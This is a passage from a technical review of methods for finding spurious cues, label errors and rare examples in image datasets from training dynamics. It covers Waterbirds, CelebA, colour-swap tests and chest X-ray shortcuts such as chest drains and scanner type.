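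In the 2023 preprint, Zhu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images in which each class usually had its own type of distortion. When 95% of the images followed this pattern, the method raised accuracy on test images with random distortions from 44.1% to 48.0%. When 99.5% did, it raised accuracy only from 23.0% to 24.2%.

For the other datasets, they reported precision and recall for the weakest subgroup instead of worst-group accuracy. The classifier found 38.9% of the blond men in CelebA, up from 37.2%. In a chest X-ray dataset, it found 34.8% of the patients over 90 whose scans showed no disease, up from 31.6%. Precision rose by about three percentage points in both cases. These gains are modest, but they required no labels during the self-supervised stage.

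The method resamples images but does not identify the cue. Its ranking is also harder to interpret than a classifier's, because a rare combination of features may be irrelevant to the task the auditor cares about.

### From a group of images to a named cue

An automatically selected group of images can improve training and still confuse a person who inspects it. Kumar used blurring to flag 462 Waterbirds images, of which only 169 were bias-conflicting. Rebalancing with these rough groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% he obtained with the true groups. But almost two thirds of the flagged images showed birds on their usual background.

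Training on only the hardest images can help or hurt, depending on the dataset. Fazla and Hashemi trained networks on only the tenth of the data with the largest early prediction errors. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 62.2% for a random tenth. On MetaShift, another photograph collection, it was 35.2%, compared with 66.0% for a random tenth.

Fazla and Hashemi give each image two scores. They first train a biased network, increasing the weight of images with a low loss. They then train a second network with the biased network's predictions already added to its output, so training mainly teaches it what the biased network missed. An image's average loss in the first network measures the difficulty of its spurious features, and its average loss in the second measures the difficulty of its core features. Using both scores to select a tenth of the data gave a worst-group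 accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds and 79.4% on MetaShift. An auditor could use the scores to find clear pictures of birds on unusual backgrounds, but would have to identify the background as the cue by other means.

In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that errors, losses and gradients can reflect label noise or ordinary difficulty. They use several pretrained networks to propose ways of splitting each class in two. To test a split, they shrink the features of the audited network that differ between the two halves, then check whether images that had looked more like another class move back towards their own. This resembles step 5 of the audit, except that it edits the network's internal features instead of the images. It also doesn't name the property that distinguishes the two halves.

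Once a cue is suspected, heat maps can help locate it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares heat maps from the audited network with those from two others, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute. If the audited network and the attribute network emphasise the same regions, after allowing for what the balanced network emphasises, those regions may contain the shortcut. The method requires labels for the attribute, so it cannot identify a cue that nobody has labelled. It is also less suited to overall brightness, which has no particular location.

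### Measuring image properties directly

If a property is already on the auditor's list, measuring how well it predicts the labels takes less work than a learning-speed audit. Datalab, an open-source tool from Cleanlab, does this for seven properties: darkness, excessive brightness, blur, lack of detail, unusual size, unusual aspect ratio and lack of colour. Cleanlab's *Datalab Issue Types* defines the score for each property as 1 minus the relative improvement in accuracy from predicting the labels with that property alone, compared with always guessing the most common class. A low score means the property is strongly correlated with the labels.

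In the invented example, always guessing "mug" is right 50% of the time and the brightness rule is right 80% of the time. The rule improves accuracy by 0.3 out of a possible 0.5, or 60%, so the score would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Lower scores are more suspicious. In *Automatically catching spurious correlations in ML datasets*, Aditya and Snorrason darkened all the chicken wings in a set of photographs of chicken wings and French fries. Datalab gave darkness a score of 0.03 and lack of detail a score of 0.09, so several properties can look suspicious at once.

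Testing directly whether an image property predicts the labels can detect a cue that every image of a class has, which a comparison of quickly and slowly learned images would miss. It also avoids training the classifier repeatedly. However, a network may ignore a property that predicts the labels, or learn it late. Datalab's list of properties includes neither hue nor background, so Datalab would not test for red 3s or birds on water.

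Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, extend direct testing to any attribute recorded with the images. They measure an attribute's utility, which is how much it reveals about the label, and its detectability, which is how well a network can infer it from the image. An attribute needs both to be a likely shortcut. In a public dataset of 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign, they found:

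| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age of patient | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Drenkow and colleagues had resized all the images to the same dimensions, but a network could still infer their original height, which may stand in for the type of camera or the clinic. To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial, fully visible marker with about the same utility as the real attributes, then reversed its link to the label in the test set. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, fell by about 0.2. This approximates a worst case, since the real attributes are harder to detect than the marker.

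Drenkow and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses, because an attribute with high utility and detectability may be medically relevant. The same caution applies to cues found through learning speed. An auditor can test the listed attributes first, then use the learning order to look for cues missing from the list.

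## Is a slow example mislabelled, rare, or missing the usual cue?

A network can learn an image late for several reasons, and they call for different actions. Take the digits again, with mostly red 3s and mostly green 7s. Four slow images labelled "3" might be:

| Image | Why the network learns it late | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An 8 with the wrong label | The other 8s teach the network a different answer | Correct the label or remove the image |
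| A 3 in a rare handwriting style | Few other images support it | Keep it |
| A neat green 3 | Its colour predicts a 7 | Give it more weight |
| A smudged 3 | Its shape is hard to make out | Usually keep it |

Giving more weight to all slow images would also give the wrong label more influence on training. Removing them all would discard the green 3, one of the few images that show that colour is unreliable.

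### Label errors among the slow images

When label errors are common, many slow images are mislabelled. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked the whole set by cumulative accuracy and by the mean probability of the given label. With either measure, more than 95% of the slowest quarter were images they had relabelled. Ranking by the number of forgetting events worked much less well.

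This was a favourable test, because random labels are often absurd. A frog labelled "truck" is easier to detect than a cat labelled "dog", the kind of mistake people make. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) uses a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong. Some correctly labelled images had about the same loss as mislabelled ones, but the trend in the network's predictions still differed. According to *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), predictions typically match the label throughout training for easy images and some of the time for hard but correctly labelled ones, but keep disagreeing with it for mislabelled ones.

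A full training record is therefore more informative than the loss at one epoch. It may still not distinguish a label error from a bias-conflicting image, because a network that relies on colour will also keep predicting "7" for a green 3.

Jiang and colleagues removed the images with the lowest C-scores (accuracy on an image when it is held out of training) from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Test accuracy rose at first, then fell once they had removed about 10,000 images. The lowest-scoring images were mostly mislabelled, but the next lowest were rare, correctly labelled images that were useful for training. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer label errors, removing low-scoring images was no better than removing random ones.

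Adding weight has the opposite risk, as Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, showed by flipping some of the training labels in Waterbirds. They tested two methods that give more weight to images or groups with a high loss. Group DRO uses labels for the groups, while AFR retrains only the last layer of a network. Worst-group accuracy was:

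| Method | No added errors | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 52.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% |

The group sizes in Waterbirds help explain the drop. Flipping 10% of the labels gives about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land the label "waterbird", while about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep theirs. Among images on land labelled "waterbird", wrong labels then outnumber right ones about seven to one. A network that relies on the background has a high loss on both the mislabelled and the correctly labelled images in this group.

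Jo and colleagues propose POTER, which weights training images using their features instead of their loss. It compares each image's features with those of a small reference set of correctly labelled, bias-conflicting images of the same class. A waterbird on land resembles the reference images and gets a large weight, while a landbird mislabelled "waterbird" resembles them less and gets a small one. Someone must label the groups in the reference set, so the method can't help with a cue that nobody has noticed.

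### Comparing loss curves with known examples

Another approach, MAP-D, adds small sets of images of known type, called probes, to the training data to find out what the training record of each type looks like. Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Metadata Archaeology*. Each set has 250 images. Some sets contain typical or atypical images, chosen by their C-scores. Others contain images that the researchers altered, for example by adding visual noise or assigning a random label.

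The method works as follows:

1. Train the network and record the loss on every image, including the probes, after each epoch.
2. For each ordinary image, find the 20 probes with the most similar sequence of losses.
3. Use the types of these 20 probes to estimate the probability of each explanation.

If 14 of the 20 nearest probes have random labels and 6 are atypical, the estimated probability of a label error is 70%. The auditor can then inspect the images most likely to be mislabelled without going through every unusual one.

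Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on held-out probes from ImageNet. The method identified about 82% of probes correctly when limited to the four types whose curves were easiest to separate, against 25% by chance. With all six types, it identified about 78%. The two added types were images with random labels and images from outside the dataset, and their curves overlapped. The overlap matters for an audit because a wrong label and an image that belongs to none of the classes are different problems.

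The atypical probes are also an imperfect standard, because some of them may be mislabelled. Siddiqui and colleagues chose them for their low C-scores, and Jiang and colleagues found mislabelled images among those with the lowest C-scores.

MAP-D can also correct labels during training. It replaces each label with a mixture of the original label and the network's current prediction, weighted by the estimated probabilities that the label is right or wrong. On CIFAR-10 with a very high rate of label errors, this gave about 59% accuracy, compared with 47% for a method designed specifically for label errors.

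Siddiqui and colleagues used a validation set with known groups as the probes to find bias-conflicting images in Waterbirds and CelebA. The method detected these images at least as well as Just Train Twice. However, to assemble such probes, the auditor must already know the cue. The method also fails if two types of image have similar loss curves.

### What a network forgets first

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) measure when a network forgets images it has learned. They divide the training set into two random halves and train a network on the first half until it classifies every image in it correctly. They then continue training on the second half only, and record the epoch at which the network starts to permanently misclassify each image from the first half. This epoch is the image's second-split forgetting time.

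They found different patterns for four types of image:

| Type of image | When the network learns it | When the network forgets it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Early | Never |
| Complex | Late | Never |
| Rare | Late | Late |
| Mislabelled | Late | Early |

The difference comes from the similar images in the second half. If an 8 in the first half is labelled "3", the second half has hundreds of correctly labelled 8s, and each one pushes the network towards calling this image an 8. A 3 in a rare style has few or no similar images in the second half, so little pushes its prediction in either direction. A complex image, such as a photograph in a dataset that also contains simple digits, still has many similar images there that support its label.

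Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with many more inputs than examples. At some point during training on the second half, the model has forgotten the mislabelled example but still classifies the rare one correctly. If this training continues forever, the model forgets the rare example too. The proof assumes that the second half has no mislabelled or rare examples.

In experiments with 10% wrong labels, they measured detection by the chance that a score ranks a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one:

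| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch learned for good | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Cumulative accuracy | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Mean probability of the label | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Number of forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting ranks combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

Forgetting time is much better at finding mislabelled images than the epoch at which the network learns an image for good, but no better than the best average over the first stage of training, which takes less computation. Its advantage is that removing the correctly labelled images it flags by mistake does less harm. When Maini and colleagues removed from CIFAR-10 the images that a network learned last, test accuracy fell further than when they removed random images. When they instead removed the images that the network forgot first, accuracy improved if there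 were label errors, and fell less than with random removal if there were none.

Forgetting time also varied less between training runs, with a correlation between random seeds of 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning time. But it depends on the learning rate in the second stage. A very small rate lets the network learn the second half without forgetting anything, and a very large one can make it forget almost everything.

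The method can also reveal a spurious feature. Maini and colleagues trained a small ResNet to tell horses from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. Horses against blue backgrounds and aeroplanes against green ones were among the first images the network forgot, so they concluded that it relied on the background. They support this with example pictures, but changing the backgrounds would test it more directly.

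Early forgetting can separate rare images from mislabelled ones, but it may not separate bias-conflicting images from mislabelled ones. The second half contains many aeroplanes against blue sky, so each training step on them pushes the network to associate blue backgrounds with "aeroplane". The network can then forget a horse against the sky as early as it forgets a mislabelled image. Automatically deleting the first images forgotten could therefore remove the horses that teach the network to ignore the sky, whereas a person looking at the pictures would see that they are horses.

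Kumar's blurring test may have a similar problem. It looks for images that a trained network has fitted individually instead of by a shared rule, but a network also has to fit mislabelled images individually.

### Separate scores for the core and spurious features

The two scores of Fazla and Hashemi address a different confusion, between an image that lacks the usual cue and one whose object is hard to recognise. Their theorem gives a condition under which a single score based on the loss mixes them up:

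βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

Here βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of aligned images. When this condition holds, the expected loss early in training is below log 2 for aligned images and above log 2 for conflicting ones.

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of aligned images minus the share of conflicting ones. If 95% of images are aligned, the factor is 0.9, so the spurious feature needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. If 60% are aligned, the spurious feature must be more than five times as strong. The theorem assumes a very wide network and a simple statistical model of the data.

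The spurious score is an image's average loss in a deliberately biased network. After each epoch of that network's training, Fazla and Hashemi give every image the weight

exp(−loss / median loss)

An image with a tenth of the median loss gets a weight of 0.90, and one with five times the median loss gets 0.007.

They then add the logarithm of the biased network's predicted probabilities to the output of a second network. Suppose the biased network gives a red 3 a 95% chance of being a 3, and a green 3 a 5% chance. If the second network starts with equal outputs for both classes, the combined loss is 0.05 for the red 3 and 3.0 for the green one. Learning colour again would therefore do little to reduce the loss. The core score is the second network's average loss when the biased network's term is left out.

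Fazla and Hashemi checked the core score on Waterbirds by training another network on birds without backgrounds. For the 100 images with the hardest core features, the two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918, where 1 means they are proportional.

To choose a training subset, the method first takes images with a high spurious score, which probably lack the usual cue. It fills any remaining places with images that have the cue, giving priority to those with easy core features. If the subset is small, it instead samples the images with the cue across the whole range of core difficulty, to keep some variety. The table compares worst-group accuracy for networks trained on all the data and on three different subsets, each a tenth of the data. Training gave each class equal weight for all the networks.

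| Dataset | All data | Tenth with largest early errors | Random tenth, groups balanced | Tenth chosen by two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 88.1% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits, 99.5% aligned | 56.6% | 52.7% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 35.2% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars, background cue | 66.0% | 28.5% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

The two scores did about as well as balancing the groups, or better, without using group labels. Their lead on coloured digits is uncertain because the balanced result had a standard deviation of nearly 14 percentage points across runs.

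The method does not check for wrong labels. A landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" would have a high spurious score, so it would probably be selected for the subset. An auditor should check the labels before using these scores to select images.

### Removing hard images that have the cue

Images with a cue differ in how strongly they lead a model to learn it. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, tested this by drawing a line through the centre of 100 CIFAR-10 training images from one class, which made up 2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set. In one version they chose the 100 images with the easiest core features, and in another the 100 with the hardest. They judged difficulty by prediction error early in training on the images without the line.

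They then added the line to test images of a different class. When the line had been on the easy images during training, the network learned to use it in the first few epochs but later stopped, and it put hardly any of the test images in the wrong class. When the line had been on the hard images, the network could misclassify nearly all of the test images.

The difference comes from the loss. The core feature soon gives an easy image a low loss, so using the line as well reduces it little. A hard image still has a high loss, which the line can reduce. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, an image's effect on the weight updates is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin in favour of the correct class. If the core feature gives an easy image a margin of 4 and a hard one a margin of 0, the hard image pushes the weights towards using the line about 28 times as strongly.

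Mulchandani and Kim found the same effect in portraits from CelebA. They trained a network to classify gender using data in which 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. The network then misclassified many women with glasses. Removing only the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on these women, while removing the easiest 97% did not help.

Removing a small share of the hardest images in each class gave a similar benefit without requiring anyone to know who wore glasses. This worked because the cue was weak. Portraits with glasses were spread evenly over the difficulty ranking, so the removed images included some of the harmful ones.

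Removing the hardest images would backfire when the cue is strong. In Waterbirds, the usual background makes even a poorly visible bird quick to learn, so most of the hardest images show birds on the unusual background. These images are the most useful ones for training. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels to remove the hardest images only from the groups with the usual background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, though they also equalised the number of images in the two classes, which may account for part of the gain.

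This is compatible with the advice to give conflicting images more weight. Training on a blurry duck on a lake makes the network more likely to rely on water, but training on a clear duck in a forest does not. Fazla and Hashemi follow the same logic when they keep the images without the cue and, among the rest, prefer those with easy core features.

### When to remove images and when to give them more weight

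The auditor should first check the labels of the slow images, since wrong labels can spoil any later reweighting. The next step depends on how strong the suspected cue is. If most slow images of a class lack a property that the fast ones share, the cue is probably strong, and the correctly labelled slow images should get more weight. If the property is equally common among fast and slow images, giving the slow ones more weight will also give more weight to images that teach the cue. Removing a few of the hardest images may then work better, provided they are not the only examples of a rare type.

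Even for a strong cue, difficulty is an imprecise guide to which examples conflict with it. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well several scores pick out these bias-conflicting examples. Its measure is average precision, roughly the share of conflicting examples near the top of a ranking. Ranking by the number of forgetting events gave 23.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 4.7% for a random ranking, and 35.9% on MetaShift, compared with 30.4%. Early prediction error was a better guide on the datasets compared.

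They also trained networks on only the 40% of images with the largest early errors. Compared with training on a random 40%, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 58.2% to 74.6% but lowered it on CelebA from 58.9% to 38.3%. Training on the easiest 40% of CelebA gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.0%. So a rule that improves accuracy on one dataset can hurt it on another, even when both have a well-known spurious feature.

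When Dharmasiri and colleagues built very small subsets with equal numbers from each group, choosing the hardest images within each group did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. The hardest images probably included label errors and pictures too unusual to be useful. Leaving out the hardest 3% of the data improved worst-group accuracy in several cases where selecting the hardest images had failed badly, such as subsets of 2% and 5% of Waterbirds.

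If the auditor has a small test set in which the suspected cue is labelled, trying both options is safer. The auditor can train one network without the hardest images and another with more weight on them, then compare their worst-group accuracies to see which option suits the dataset.

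## What do learning-speed studies find in real photographs and medical scans?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the cue or had labels for it. There is less evidence from datasets where neither is true. Networks learn some kinds of photograph before others, but the order differs between datasets, and researchers have not directly linked it to colour or brightness. The cases are clearer in chest X-rays, where medical equipment and the type of scanner affected what the network learned.

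### Visual clutter and learning order

To find out what might explain the learning order that networks share, Pliushch and colleagues computed four statistics for each image:

- **Entropy:** how varied the grey levels are within small windows, averaged over the image.
- **Segment count:** the number of regions into which an algorithm divides the image.
- **Edge strength:** the total strength of the boundaries in the image.
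- **Frequency content:** the percentage of wave components needed to reproduce the image almost exactly.

A photo of a plane in a clear sky would usually score low on most of these statistics, and a photo of a crowded street would score high. At each epoch, the researchers averaged each statistic over the training images that all five of their networks classified correctly. If the average rises during training, the networks learned low-scoring images first.

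On Pascal VOC, average entropy rose along with agreement between the networks, with a correlation of 0.88. The networks also tended to learn images with large objects first, and images with few labelled objects. On other datasets the direction was reversed:

| Dataset | Images learned first | Strength of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Lower entropy, fewer segments, fewer frequencies | Clear, except for edge strength |
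| KTH-TIPS2b (textures) | Higher entropy, more segments, stronger edges, more frequencies | Clear |
| ImageNet | Higher entropy, more segments, more frequencies | Small changes |
| CIFAR-10 | Mostly as for ImageNet | Marginal |

Pliushch and colleagues suggest that networks rely on texture in ImageNet, where objects are centred with little background, so richly textured images are easier to learn. Pascal photographs show more background, which may make cluttered images harder. They did not test this explanation. CIFAR-10 images are so small and so similar on these measures that average entropy stayed near 6.5 throughout training. Even on Pascal, switching from DenseNet121 to ResNet-50 weakened the correlations and eliminated the one for frequency content.

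The correlation of 0.88 is across epochs, not images, so it doesn't show that entropy predicts when a network learns a particular image. If agreement rose from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% while average entropy rose from 6.50 to 6.51, 6.52 and 6.53, the correlation would be 1, even though entropy had barely changed and would be almost useless for that prediction. The epochs are also not independent, because most of the images that the networks agree on at one epoch are still agreed on at the next.

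Lighting also had an effect in the texture dataset, which contains photographs of materials taken under several lighting conditions and from several angles and distances. The networks were slower to agree on materials lit from the front than on those lit in other ways, and quicker to agree on materials photographed from the front. Distance made no clear difference. Since each sample of a material appears under varied lighting, the lighting probably did not predict the label. It may have affected learning speed only by making the texture more or less visible.

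None of these results measures colour bias directly. The entropy statistic is calculated from greyscale images and reflects how much brightness varies, so a dark image and a bright one can have the same entropy. The averages also combine all the classes. If aeroplanes were easy to recognise and usually photographed against plain sky, low entropy would be associated with fast learning in the averages even if it made no difference among the aeroplane images.

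### Why easy images look alike

Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, examined the images themselves. They trained each architecture 10 times and averaged each image's loss across the runs at a chosen point in training. They called the 10% of images with the lowest average loss "easy" and the 10% with the highest "hard".

In both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the easy images looked alike and the hard ones were varied. To illustrate this, Kishida and Nakayama averaged 500 easy pictures of horses pixel by pixel, and did the same for 500 random and 500 hard ones. Pictures that share a pose and background leave a recognisable shape in the average, while varied pictures blur into a uniform patch. The average of the hard horses was the most uniform. Many of the same images were easy or hard for different convolutional networks, especially early in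 training.

They attribute this to two kinds of bias in how people collect photographs. Selection bias means some types of object are overrepresented, such as sports cars in a class of cars. Capture bias means people tend to photograph an object the same way, such as a dog facing the camera. Like Jiang and colleagues, they argue that similar images reinforce one another during training. If a dataset contained many white dogs and few black ones, the network would learn the white dogs first.

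The dogs are only an illustration, and Kishida and Nakayama did not test whether selection bias causes the order. A direct test would vary the proportion of white dogs in the training set and check whether the order changes. They also gave their networks contrast-normalised images, which all have about the same overall brightness and contrast, so those two properties are unlikely to explain which images were easy, although differences in hue, pose or background could.

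They did test one consequence of the idea, that many easy images should be redundant. Removing mostly easy images reduced accuracy less than removing mostly hard ones. This held until so many images were gone that accuracy dropped sharply. The best method removed easy images in steps, a tenth of the dataset at a time, and recalculated which images were easy after each step. With 30% of ImageNet removed, accuracy was about 1.1 percentage points higher with this method than with random removal.

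Kishida and Nakayama attribute the sharp drop to biases that the training and test images share. If most dogs in both sets are white, a network that never learned white dogs will do badly on the test, while one that fails on black dogs will lose little accuracy.

The timing of the measurement also matters. On CIFAR-10, only 13% to 24% of the images that were easy at the beginning of training were also among the easiest at the end, depending on the architecture, compared with 10% expected by chance. An auditor who ranks images by their final loss will therefore find a largely different group from the one the network learned first.

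### The missing test of colour and brightness

No published study appears to have ranked ordinary photographs by learning speed and compared that ranking with their mean colour, brightness or contrast. The closest evidence is about how networks behave on whole sets of images. Refinetti and colleagues and Belrose and colleagues showed that networks are sensitive to means and covariances early in training, and Ricci and colleagues showed that they use amplitude before phase. These results make it plausible that a network would learn the reddest or brightest images of a class first, but they do not show this.

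The missing study would need little computation because researchers could use existing training records for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They could calculate each image's mean colour, brightness and contrast, and correlate these with learning speed within each class. As in an audit, they would then have to change any property that correlates with learning speed and retrain.

### Evidence that classifiers rely on colour

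Other methods show that colour affects classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues developed a way to find the pixels and colours that support a prediction (*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2019). For a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, the explanations for school buses were mostly yellow, while those for minivans consisted mainly of edges.

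To check this, they rearranged the red, green and blue channels of the validation images. Such a swap turns pure yellow into magenta or cyan, but leaves greys unchanged. They then counted how many of the images that the network had classified correctly were still correct, averaged over two different swaps:

| Class | Images correct before the swap | Still correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| Redbone (a breed of dog) | 31 | 0% |
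| Orange (the fruit) | 35 | 1.4% |
| School bus | 42 | 8.3% |
| Minivan | 21 | 83.3% |
| Pickup truck | 28 | 96.4% |
| Zebra | 47 | 100% |

In 80 of the 1,000 classes, at least 75% of these images were no longer classified correctly. The swap produces unnatural pictures, which may account for some of the errors, but the network performed well on equally unnatural pictures of minivans and pickup trucks.

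Relying on colour is sometimes reasonable, because oranges are usually orange and coat colour helps distinguish dog breeds. For school buses, it depends on where people use the classifier, since a network that relies on yellow may fail in a country where school buses are another colour. The experiment measures how much the network depends on colour, but not whether colour is a spurious feature.

Data attribution gives a different kind of evidence by estimating how much each training image raised or lowered a network's confidence on a given test image. In 2024, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues applied it to seven ImageNet classes in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*. Within each class, they looked for held-out images whose predictions depended on very different parts of the training set, then inspected the two extremes. Some differed in colour, such as white and yellow cauliflowers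 or the coats of red wolves. Others differed in whether a frequently co-occurring object was present, such as a person alongside a tench (a freshwater fish).

They then removed the training images that seemed to harm the weaker group and retrained the network, which improved worst-group accuracy for these classes. This improvement supports the diagnosis more strongly than the pictures alone. However, they sorted only 50 test images per class into groups by hand, so the accuracy for each group is imprecise. Cauliflower colour also varied with whether the cauliflower was cooked, so it is hard to tell which of the two mattered.

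Neither study used learning speed, so we can't tell from them whether the network learned the yellow buses or white cauliflowers early. Together they still give an auditor good reason to include colour among the properties to compare between images learned quickly and images learned slowly.

### Chest X-rays and chest drains

Murali and colleagues looked for spurious features in medical scans by recording prediction depth during training, since low depths would be suspicious in such difficult tasks. An unfinished network may have no clear prediction for some images, so they left an image's depth undefined when its nearest neighbours' votes were close to evenly split in any of the last three layers.

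In one study, researchers trained DenseNet121 networks on three collections of chest X-rays. Two of the collections were biased because they combined sources. One took its COVID-19 cases from online repositories and its other images from a hospital dataset. The other took 90% of its pneumonia cases from one hospital collection and 90% of its healthy cases from another. The networks trained on these two collections settled on a class for many images within the first four layers, and heat maps for layer 4 highlighted areas outside the lungs. The networks had probably learned to recognise the source of an image, since each source has its own markings and image quality.

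The third collection came from a single source, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The task was to detect pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. These drains, which were already in the images rather than added artificially, made pneumothorax easier to predict.

After one epoch, the distribution of prediction depths had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two changed little during the rest of training, while the peak at layer 88 grew as the network learned harder images. Heat maps for the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks. The suspicious peaks were visible within two epochs in every dataset with spurious features that Murali and colleagues examined. Overall accuracy curves did not reveal the problem.

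They then tested the trained network separately on patients with and without drains, using the same healthy patients for comparison. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.74 for those without, so the network ranked a healthy patient above a sick one in 6% of comparisons when the sick patient had a drain and in 26% when they did not.

This is strong evidence that the network did worse on patients without drains, but weaker evidence that the drains were the only reason. Patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as the severity of their condition or their position during the X-ray. Removing the drains from the images would distinguish between these explanations. The drain labels may also contain errors, because they came from another network that Murali and colleagues had trained on labels extracted from radiology reports at a different hospital.

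Earlier research had already identified the drains as a problem, so this experiment was not a blind discovery either. The researchers could see from the early peaks that many images were suspiciously easy, but people had to look at the images to find a likely cause, as with the horses and aeroplanes that the network forgot early.

### Two scanners at one hospital

A study from March 2026 came closer to finding an unknown bias through learning curves. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, used PadChest, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital with two makes of scanner. They again chose pneumothorax as the task. The training images were divided almost equally between the scanners, but the cases were not:

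| Scanner | Training images | With pneumothorax | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 43,047 | 270 | 0.63% |
| Imaging Dynamics | 43,413 | 36 | 0.08% |

A Philips image was about 7.6 times as likely to show pneumothorax, so a network that could recognise the scanner could use it as a cue.

Sourget and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks and recorded the probability assigned to each test image's correct label at every epoch. Among the test images with pneumothorax, three had a much lower average probability than the rest. These three were the only positive test images from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. When the researchers trained on Philips images alone, the three no longer stood out, even though the training data included no images from their scanner.

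Three images are very little evidence. All three patients were men, so sex was another possible explanation, but the curves for these images were similar when the researchers trained on men only. The curves for patients without pneumothorax also differed by scanner, and that comparison included more than 10,000 images from each scanner.

The published accuracy figures support the same conclusion. The networks trained on both scanners had an AUC of 0.80 on the whole test set, but only 0.64 among Philips images and 0.53 among Imaging Dynamics images. The overall AUC can be higher than both because it also includes comparisons between images from different scanners. Ranking every Philips image above every Imaging Dynamics image, without considering the lungs, would give an AUC of about 0.73 on this test set. Much of the networks' apparent success could therefore come from recognising the scanner.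 The 0.73 figure depends much less on the three unusual cases, because 74 of the 77 positive test images came from Philips.

These curves track test images, whereas most learning-speed audits track training images. The network cannot memorise test images, so a gap caused by a shortcut may last longer. But a test set can contain very few images from rare groups, as was the case here.

### Who is harmed

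A spurious feature mainly harms people who have the condition but lack the usual cue. A patient with a chest drain has usually been diagnosed already. Murali and colleagues' classifier therefore worked best for the patients who needed it least, and a hospital that used it for screening could miss untreated cases. In PadChest, the people at risk are patients with pneumothorax who were X-rayed on the scanner where the condition was rare in the training data.

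A model can also do worse on one group without any spurious feature. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied datasets in which each group had the same number of images and group membership did not predict the label. They built one from CIFAR-100 by combining an easy group, where a network had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, with a hard group, where it had to tell medium-sized mammals from carnivores.

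A ResNet-18 learned the training images of the easy group much faster. It eventually classified all the training images in both groups correctly, but remained less accurate on test images from the hard group. To find out how much of this gap came from training the groups together, Bell and Sagun also trained a separate network on each group. They compared the two gaps with an amplification factor:

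k = (accuracy gap when trained together) / (accuracy gap when trained separately)

Across 30 combinations of tasks, k was about 1.19 for ResNet-18, so a difference of 10 percentage points between separate networks would become about 12 in a shared network. This factor was highest early in training and then fell to slightly above 1, so stopping training early could make the disparity worse. For LeNet, a much smaller network, k was 0.84, but LeNet was also less accurate overall.

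They found similar disparities in photographs of people and households. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, they trained a network to estimate age, using the same number of images and the same age distribution for each racial group. The racial labels record how annotators perceived the people. Accuracy was lowest for faces labelled Black, and in all but one comparison the gap with another group was larger than training on each group separately would predict. On Dollar Street, which shows household objects from around the world, the network did worst on images from the poorest quarter of households. The mix of objects differed between income groups, which may explain part of the gap.

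Bell and Sagun measured learning speed only in the CIFAR-100 experiment, so we do not know whether the networks also learned the disadvantaged groups more slowly in FairFace and Dollar Street. The CIFAR-100 result shows that a slowly learned group can end up with lower accuracy even when the data are balanced and no shortcut separates the groups.

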